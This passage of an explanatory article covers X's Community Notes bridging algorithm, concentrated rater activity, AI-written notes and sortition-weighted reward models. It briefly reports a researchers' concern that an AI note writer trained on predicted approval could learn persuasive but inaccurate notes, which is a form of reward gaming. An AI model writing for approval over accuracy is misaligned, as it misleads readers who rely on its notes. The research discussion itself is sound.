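Fitting note A requires 0.2 + $i_n$ + $f_n$ = 1 in one camp and 0.2 + $i_n$ − $f_n$ = 0 in the other, so its note term is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0.5. The camps agree on note B, so its viewpoint is zero and its note term is 0.5. Note A would rank higher by a simple count, but only note B passes the threshold.

The fitting procedure also penalises large values, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as viewpoint. This matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose 10 people, all from the +1 camp, rate a note as helpful. Any note term and viewpoint that add up to 0.8 would fit those ratings perfectly. The combination with the smallest penalty is a viewpoint of 0.67 and a note term of 0.13, so X would not display the note. With equal penalties, the note term would be 0.4 and the note would just pass.

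In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by Twitter's earlier rule, which required at least 84% of ratings to be helpful, the reduction was 22%. Wojcik and colleagues had also used that survey to choose between algorithms, which may have inflated the result for the one they chose. A new survey in April 2022 found a reduction of about 26%.

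In the December survey, bridging raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, compared with the simpler rules. Bridging should produce a larger gain among Republicans if the simpler rules had mostly selected notes that Democrats liked.

### Who rates the notes?

Community Notes contributors volunteer and choose which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most polarised, and they repeatedly rated notes on posts by the same authors, more often than chance would explain.

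X publishes the ratings and the algorithm's code, so the researchers could test how much the most active raters mattered by deleting their ratings and rerunning the algorithm. Without the 10 most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed. Removing the 10,000 most active, about 0.8% of raters (the paper gives a percentage 100 times too small), had a much larger effect. The notes rated not helpful before and after this removal overlapped by only 69%.

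These tests show that a few people can decide the outcome for some notes, but not that those outcomes are wrong. Heavy raters supply a lot of data, so removing them leaves the algorithm with less evidence about everybody's viewpoint. Removing the same number of ratings at random would help to separate the effect of losing data from the effect of losing those particular raters, but Nudo and colleagues don't report such a test. They suggest capping how much any one person can contribute, or giving less weight to the most active raters.

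The 2022 algorithm narrowed the pool of raters further by ignoring people whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with related rules, this removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filter was meant to exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude careful people who often disagreed with those verdicts.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by March 2025, X had displayed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading and had judged 3% unhelpful, leaving 85% undecided. Some of the undecided notes had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support, but only from one side. As with a low score on Reddit, undecided status alone doesn't show whether people objected to a note or hardly anyone saw it.

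### Training AI writers on predicted ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI models write notes while people continued to rate them, and using the ratings to train the AI writers. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and those predictions would be used to calculate the draft's expected note term. The AI writer would then be trained to raise that number.

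This differs from an ordinary reward model, which learns a single score from whoever supplied the labels. If 80% of the ratings came from one camp, a model trained on that score could get most of its reward from output that appeals to that camp, while a model rewarded for the expected note term would need output that appeals to both camps.

Li and colleagues recognised that an AI writer trained on approval, even from several viewpoints, could learn to produce notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so the researchers suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high predicted scores. Too many AI-written notes could also overwhelm the volunteers who rate them.

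X began accepting AI-written notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, an AI writer built by X's Community Notes team produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. One of the writer's two models was trained on what people had found helpful. The paper doesn't say whether the reward used separate predictions for different viewpoints, so it is unclear whether this tests the 2025 proposal.

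The system reduces the burden on raters by filtering out weak drafts and deleting notes that seem likely to fail. As a result, X's writer used only 22% of all ratings. But the system can delete a note after three ratings if the predicted chance of failure is high enough, so the first few raters can get a note deleted before anyone else judges it.

Whether people prefer AI-written notes depends on which notes are compared. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers choose from posts that users have said need context, while people can write about any post. Some human-written notes also argue that a post isn't misleading, and X doesn't intend to display those publicly.

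Li and Bakker's field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), found much smaller differences. Among notes with at least 10 ratings, X displayed 18.7% of the AI-written ones and 20.9% of the human ones. Among notes with at least 30 or at least 50 ratings, the display rates did not clearly differ. AI-written notes were less likely to be judged unhelpful at all three thresholds.

### Why bridging doesn't measure average opinion

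In the simplified example, the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the overall mean. Each camp gets equal weight, however many people belong to it. Bridging is therefore similar to post-stratification by viewpoint, except that post-stratification weights each camp by its share of the population.

Suppose 80% of a forum's readers belong to the +1 camp. Then 80% of readers approve of note A and 70% approve of note B, but bridging still ranks note B higher. That ranking is sensible for a platform that wants notes both sides will trust, but it is wrong as a measure of which note more readers approve of.

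The same model could answer that question if the researcher knew the readers' average viewpoint. With 80% at +1 and 20% at −1, the average is 0.6. The predicted approval of note A is then

$$0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8,$$

or 80%, which is correct. But the algorithm infers viewpoints only from ratings, so it has no viewpoint for people who have never rated anything. The correction would again have to assume that non-raters resemble raters, or rely on a survey.

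Bridging also provides the least information about the subjects people disagree on most. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern in British, French and German elections. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were displayed. Someone who inferred norms only from displayed notes would learn that people dislike fraud, but much less about contested political norms.

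Applying the method to forum votes would require a record of how each account voted on each item, with the same accounts voting on many items. X releases such a record for Community Notes, but Reddit doesn't release one for its votes.

### Reward models weighted by population

Developers can apply the same ideas to reward models by giving some people's judgments more weight in training. Normally, each preference pair adds one term to the total error that training tries to reduce. With weights, the total becomes

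$$-\sum_k w_k \log \sigma\left(R_{\text{preferred},k} - R_{\text{rejected},k}\right),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the person who judged pair *k*.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) took the weights from sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The lottery picks a panel at random, subject to quotas that make the panel resemble the population. They tried training only on a panel's judgments, and also training on everyone's judgments, weighted by each person's chance of selection.

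For example, suppose 1,600 men and 400 women have judged responses, and the panel must include 50 of each. A man has a 3.1% chance of selection and a woman 12.5%, so a woman's judgments would count four times as much as a man's, which gives men and women the same total weight.

One study used a public dataset that records raters' demographics, and compared the trained models with 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had produced separately. Weighting everyone's judgments worked better than leaving them unweighted. Training only on the panel worked best, even though it discards data. The advantage grew with model size.

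Demographic weights are likely to correct less of the error in forum votes than in those raters' judgments, because the raters judged responses for a dataset, while a forum user decides whether to vote after seeing a comment. In the example where occasional readers who disapproved were more likely to vote, reweighting raised estimated approval from 37% to 47%, but true approval was 60%. If each vote were one comparison between two answers, the error in the learned reward gap would fall from 0.93 to 0.54, leaving more than half of it uncorrected.

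*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) chooses weights for a different purpose, which is to train specialised reward models on preference data from mixed sources. These weights need not make the data represent a population, because the data that best predict one group's choices may come from a very unrepresentative source. But if the target were a random sample of readers' choices, this weighting could help a developer find the votes that best predict what those readers want.

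Developers can't weight public forum votes by demographic group because the voters are anonymous. A chatbot company could give more weight to reactions from the kinds of users who rarely leave them, but it would still need to ask some of the silent users what they thought, since those who do react may have the strongest opinions.
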